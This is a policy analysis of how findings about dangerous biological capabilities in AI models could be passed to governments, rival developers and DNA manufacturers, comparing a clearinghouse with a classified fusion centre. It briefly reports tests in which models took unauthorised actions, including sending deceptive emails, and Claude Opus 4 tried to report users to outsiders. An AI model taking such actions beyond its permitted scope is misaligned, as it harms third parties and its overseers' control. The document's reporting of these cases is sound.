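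A page of agreed facts might have shortened the dispute. The government could have set out in writing what the testers achieved, how many of them reproduced it, whether other models gave the same help and how confident officials were. Anthropic could then have answered each point. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, so their engineers also had a direct channel to compare results.

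A similar dispute about biology would be harder to settle, because Anthropic might have only harmless stand-ins to test and the officials' reasons for concern might be classified. Even if the officials were right, they might have no way to convince the company.

The affair may also make companies more reluctant to report problems. A developer that tells an agency about a weakness in its own model now knows that the agency could respond by taking the product off the market. When a company reports a weakness in a rival's model, the rival may suspect a commercial motive. Agencies could reduce both problems by promising to show a developer the evidence before restricting its model, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

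Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that, after the dispute, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The scale that the Forum released in November covers only cyberattacks, so a disagreement about biology would still begin without a shared scale. The dispute also prompted a proposal for a classified fusion centre, where officials and companies could examine the evidence in such disputes together.

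### Britain and the international network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, as did the US government and private groups. A developer that works with both governments can receive two independent assessments and, if its agreements allow, tell each government about the other's concerns.

The June directive showed how fragile this arrangement is. Its ban on access by any foreign national would, on its face, have covered British government testers. An ally could help look for a weakness and then lose access to the model just when the US government decided the weakness was serious. If the US government restricts a model over biological risk, it should consider exempting allied testers, who might confirm or correct the finding.

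The British institute also reports problems publicly. In July 2026, during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Nolan. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. It said it was adding new controls and real-time monitoring.

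Other testers could use this account to check their own set-ups, and it reached developers that have no agreement with either government. It named both models and gave the facts readers needed to avoid exaggerating the danger. A biological result would need a narrower audience, but a confidential notice could likewise state what happened, under which test conditions, and what the testers changed afterwards.

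On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced a second body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million more, mostly as computing resources, model credits and access to their models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit and work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory.

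The announcement describes research partnerships but no procedure for passing on warnings, which the lab will probably need. Its biologists will be using powerful models from competing companies for real scientific work, so they may notice a dangerous ability that a standard test misses. They would have to decide whether to tell only the model's developer, or also its rival and the government. That decision could be uncomfortable because up to two thirds of the lab's initial backing comes from those two developers. The lab could avoid the problem by agreeing at the outset to also send every such finding to the AI Security Institute, which can check whether other companies' models have the same ability.

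Beyond these two countries, government testing bodies belong to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network can share methods much more safely than findings. If its members agree on a harmless stand-in test for class K, each can run it on the models it has access to and tell the others only that developers in its country should look at the subject. Sending the models' answers abroad would put them under several countries' secrecy and disclosure laws, and the developer may have given them to one government on the condition that it not share them.

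## Proposals for a clearinghouse and a classified fusion centre

A developer with a worrying biological finding can tell the Frontier Model Forum or CAISI, but neither has the job of getting the warning to everyone who can act on it. Two proposals would give an office that job. One, from 2024, is for a clearinghouse, a central office that would receive reports, sort them and send each to those who can act on it. The other, from July 2026, is for a centre where company staff and intelligence analysts with security clearances would examine the most sensitive findings together.

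### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues developed the clearinghouse idea in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) through interviews with 66 experts. They adapted coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the software security practice that Microsoft's team also followed, to give defenders as much time as possible to prepare. Defenders have that time only while malicious actors don't yet know what a model can do or can't get hold of it.

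The design has three roles. Finders, who discover a dangerous capability, include developers' own testers, outside evaluators, government laboratories and independent researchers. The clearinghouse is the coordinator and receives their reports. Defenders, who respond, include government agencies, AI companies, cloud computing providers and DNA manufacturers. Employees who think their company is hiding a finding would have a separate route to officials who understand AI.

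A report would name the developer and the model, describe every test for dangerous capabilities and its result, and set out the planned safeguards. It would also include the amount of computing power used for training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing model. Companies that failed to report, or reported inaccurately, would face penalties.

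The coordinator's staff would check which field a report belongs to and how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying a scale CISA uses for software flaws. It sorts flaws by the response they need, from "Track" through "Attend" to "Act". Officials would have to agree on what the ratings mean, because one might call a danger "high" at ten expected deaths and another only at 1,000. Reports from known developers and evaluators could carry an electronic signature that moves them up the queue.

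Biological reports would go to a working group led, tentatively, by the Department of Health and Human Services. The group would have eleven other members, including parts of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health, the State Department and the Pentagon. Three more offices would join every working group, and another two would join only when a case concerned their field. The biological group would inform the President and the National Security Council of very large risks, such as a threat of hundreds of deaths.

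In the paper's biological example, academic researchers test a new version of a biological design tool before release and find that it could help someone develop a weapon. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. The working group confirms the finding in a military laboratory. It then asks the developer to restrict access, works with DNA manufacturers to improve screening, and explores whether the tool could speed up vaccine design.

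O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, or more than one a week. That seems manageable for sorting reports but not for investigating them, so the working groups would have to do most of the scientific work.

The paper considered four federal offices as hosts. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a companion memo by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), chose the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The Bureau already received the reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required from developers. The other three were CISA, an office in the Department of Energy, and the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. A private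 coordinator could start without new legislation and hire more easily, but it might need protection from antitrust lawsuits to pass information between companies.

The memo limited the clearinghouse to reports about capabilities, because these can arrive before anyone has done harm. It left incidents and suspicious actors to other channels, such as ISACs. The clearinghouse would therefore accept the invented class K result but not a report about the platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case.

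### What the government has adopted since 2024

The federal government has mostly moved away from this design. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the compulsory reports. His own order of June 2026 is voluntary, and both it and the clearinghouse it created cover only cyber threats. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026) noted that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. A developer that skips this evaluation will have no findings to report.

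California and New York have gone further. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 California law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to state authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. New York requires developers to publish a safety protocol before they deploy a new frontier model and to keep detailed test results. But a capability found in testing may not count as an incident, and a rival developer would learn of a California report only if the state passed it on.

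CAISI comes closest to the proposed coordinator, but it cannot require reports and has no published procedure for warning rival developers or DNA manufacturers.

### The AI Threat Fusion Center

Hersman's proposal, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), came two weeks after the government and Anthropic settled their June dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It called the dispute a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. Hersman once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. She expects a similar crisis over biology and thinks it will be harder to handle. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, but biological attacks are rare, and much of what governments know about the threat is highly classified.

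Her AI Threat Fusion Center would let intelligence agencies and AI developers exchange classified information. The agencies would tell developers how hostile groups try to acquire weapons, so that developers could design realistic tests and better filters. Developers would tell the agencies how such groups use the developers' models. The centre would also run classified tests, advise on whether releasing a dual-use dataset would be hazardous, and issue warnings in a crisis.

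Under Hersman's proposal, companies could share patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, findings about capabilities, and evidence of foreign targeting or misuse. They would not share proprietary information or logs that identify users.

The centre would need people with security clearances in both companies and government. Clearing company staff is slow and only US citizens would qualify, so Hersman proposes a small permanent core. Other experts could receive a one-time "read-on", which gives access to a particular secret. Everyone else would rely on tear-line versions and on rules that lower a document's classification after a set time. Companies would lend staff, share the costs and help govern the centre.

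A legal barrier would prevent the government from taking punitive regulatory or law enforcement action based on information that companies share. The centre would do no police work and collect no foreign intelligence. Hersman models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies under legal rules that protect information about Americans.

That barrier would need an exception so that the police could act if a developer reported a user who seemed about to release a pathogen. The centre could copy the 2015 Act's rule for specific threats of death or serious harm. Companies would need to know in advance exactly when the exception applied.

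Hersman would start with biology, because experts broadly agree that the risk is coming and the existing cyber channels do not address it. She hoped to build the centre into the partnerships that the White House's June memorandum required agencies to develop within 120 days. That period ended in early October, and no measure the White House has made public creates such a centre.

### One warning in both systems

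Suppose again that a developer finds its unreleased model gives substantial help with class K. Suppose also that American intelligence knows a foreign weapons programme has been stuck on class K for two years. Neither proposal sets a timetable for passing on a warning, so the days below are invented.

In the clearinghouse, the coordinator rates the report "Attend" on the first day and sends it to the biology group on the second. The group spends two weeks checking the result with harmless stand-ins before it warns other developers and DNA manufacturers. A group member from the Pentagon may know about the foreign programme but can't mention it to colleagues who lack clearances.

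An analyst in the fusion centre sees the connection on the second day. On the third day, cleared employees at the other developers hear the full reason for concern. Their engineers receive a one-sentence instruction to test released models for class K that week.

| | Clearinghouse | Fusion centre |
|---|---|---|
| Health officials | Full report on day 2 | Only if they have clearances and the centre includes them |
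| Rival developers | A warning in week 3, without the intelligence | The full reason for cleared staff on day 3, and a short instruction for engineers |
| DNA manufacturers | A version written for them in week 3 | Nothing, unless the centre writes a version for them |
| Foreign staff and allied testers | Possibly a warning, if export law allows | At most the short instruction |
| Chance of a leak | About 21 per cent | About 9 per cent |

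The last row assumes that each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking what it receives. The clearinghouse's report reaches 23 organisations: the coordinator, the 17 offices in the biology group and five rival developers. The fusion centre's report reaches nine: the centre, three intelligence or laboratory partners, and the same five developers.

A leak from the fusion centre would do more damage, though, because it would also reveal what the United States knows about the foreign programme. At these figures, the centre's expected harm is lower only if a leak there would do less than about 2.4 times as much damage as one from the clearinghouse.

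Much of the clearinghouse's leak risk comes from the number of organisations on its mailing list. O'Brien and colleagues count it as an advantage that the coordinator can send a report to a whole working group at once. If the coordinator sent the details only to the health department, one laboratory and the five developers, eight organisations would hold them, including the coordinator. The chance of a leak would then fall to about 8 per cent. The other offices could receive a short notice and ask for more if they needed it.

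The two systems could also work together, with a clearinghouse taking reports from anyone and passing the few that might touch on classified intelligence to a fusion centre. Hersman wants her centre to fill gaps in the existing channels, so she would probably accept this division of labour.

### How export control law discourages warnings

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Exporting certain information about how to produce dangerous pathogens or toxins can require a licence, and giving it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. A developer might therefore need a licence to email a detailed finding to its London office or show it to a foreign employee in California.

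Breaking these rules can lead to civil penalties and criminal charges, so Hersman argues that keeping quiet can be safer for a company. Because the rules generally do not apply to information that is already public, a careful private message to a foreign developer can carry more legal risk than a blog post with the same content.

Short warnings should cause less trouble, because a sentence asking rivals to test their models on class K contains almost no technical information. The annex listing the tasks and the biologists' reasoning might fall under the controls. But a company's lawyers may need days to decide what the controls cover, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers who might be the best people to judge or fix the problem.

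Other laws can discourage companies from investigating at all. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model works out something classified, such as a nuclear secret, the tester who receives the answer could face criminal penalties. Confirming that a model can help make an illegal substance may itself involve breaking the law. A frontier developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessments of CBRN weapons and explosives because of the risks of liability and regulation. Egan, Michaels and Withers cite this advice in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, their November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

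Hersman proposes a formal centre with a clear mandate, which could settle who may receive sensitive dual-use information and how they must handle it. Hersman also proposes that Congress create safe harbours from export control law, similar to the 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits. A narrow safe harbour might cover only findings that a company sends to the centre or to recipients the centre has approved, so that nobody could use it to excuse ordinary technology transfers.

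Sharing warnings with allies would remain difficult. Hersman thinks a fully joint international centre would take too long to negotiate, so she would build on the existing link between CAISI and the British AI Security Institute, and perhaps later include Australia, Canada and New Zealand, if the partners can deal with the export rules. In the meantime, the Commerce Department could publish a model warning, like the one-sentence request about class K, and confirm that it needs no licence.

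### Disagreements over host, duty and triggers

The Bureau of Industry and Security is a less attractive host than it was in 2024. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, so a developer may hesitate to disclose a weakness to the office that administers them. Egan and colleagues would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and give it $59.2 million a year, compared with $10–20 million in the 2025 financial year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would accept either office.

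*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is the natural place to collect classified intelligence, while CAISI is better placed to gather reports from industry. This division suits biology well because developers would keep a civilian contact that has no power to punish them, and CAISI could ask the intelligence office whether a finding matched a known threat.

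The proposals also differ on whether companies should have to report. Kraprayoon and colleagues would require reporting for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures a model's size rather than its biological capability, so a smaller specialised model could fall below it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, would also consider biological capability. They would require testing and incident reporting above set thresholds, and offer tax credits and liability protection to companies that comply.

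Egan and colleagues propose keeping reporting voluntary for now while officials prepare a plan for compulsory reporting in case companies stop cooperating. Their own evidence suggests that companies could stop. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, in some tests, tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders. Later tests found that several competitors' models sometimes did the same. A company that volunteers bad news can look more dangerous than one that says nothing. Requiring all companies to report would remove much of that disadvantage.

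Raj Panjabi, who served in President Biden's White House, is more concerned with what happens after a report arrives. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a 2023 alert that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They checked data from nearby hospitals, found no unusual rise in cases and decided not to alert the President.

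Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, each paired with an action agreed in advance, and he criticises the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for letting companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. He proposes watching for three things:

- someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement
- an order for an AI-generated DNA sequence of concern, or an attempt to use one in an automated laboratory
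- proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

These are good signs to watch for, because they concern physical work and not just a model's answers. The actions Panjabi pairs with them are less convincing. For the first trigger he proposes independent testing of models before release, and for the second, tools for tracing AI-generated designs. Both are meant to detect problems, so they need to be in place before the trigger occurs. In the bird flu case, by contrast, everyone knew that the trigger would lead to a call to the President and billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments.

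A trigger for onward sharing could be just as definite. For example, if independent testers found that two companies' models each helped beginners to complete class K with harmless materials, the coordinator would have to warn every frontier developer within 24 hours and the DNA manufacturers within 48. Rosen and Covino similarly propose tying warning signs to planned responses, such as stricter export controls. Egan and colleagues suggest that officials write playbooks listing the powers available in each scenario, so that they don't have to look for legal authority during an emergency.

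### Theft, clearances, punishment and surveillance

A central store of dangerous findings would be an obvious target for spies, who could learn more by combining the reports than from each one separately. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort a report. The coordinator could go further by leaving the exact prompts and answers with the developer and deleting its own copies once the problem is fixed. If it received 1,000 reports a year and kept them all, it would hold 5,000 after five years, but deleting each report after a year would keep the total to about 1,000. Foreign intelligence services would still try to break in, but they already have reason to attack the developers, which hold the original findings.

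Clearances would exclude many people who need to know. Smaller companies may have no cleared staff, and foreign developers such as Mistral and DeepSeek could not expect to join an American intelligence centre. Hersman accepts this limit and relies on tear lines to reach everyone else. Rosen and Covino would also maintain a reserve of cleared experts for the government to call on in a crisis. Neither measure would let a foreign developer question the evidence behind a warning, and some developers may ignore a warning they can't question.

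CSET adds that too much government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and prevent outside experts from helping. An unclassified clearinghouse would partly avoid this problem, which is a good reason to build one even without the fusion centre.

Companies may fear that an honest report will lead to a ban like the one in June. Hersman's legal barrier addresses this fear, but it can only cover information that comes through the centre. CAISI might find the same weakness in its own tests, and no government would promise to ignore a model that could help someone cause a pandemic. Officials could more credibly promise not to penalise a company for the act of reporting.

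The two designs pose different risks to scientists. The clearinghouse would handle reports about models, so it would have little reason to collect information about their users. The fusion centre would receive suspicious prompts and patterns of behaviour. Even without a name, a detailed question about an unusual virus might point to one of a handful of laboratories. The legal rules that Hersman wants to copy protect information about Americans. They would probably have protected few of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases, who were working from regions where Claude isn't available.

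Leaving out identities also prevents analysts from making the background checks that Koblentz recommends. As a compromise, the developer could keep the user's identity and release it only if an independent reviewer agreed that the evidence justified a closer look. The reviewer could apply the same test to foreign scientists as to Americans and order the centre to delete the report if the suspicion proved unfounded.
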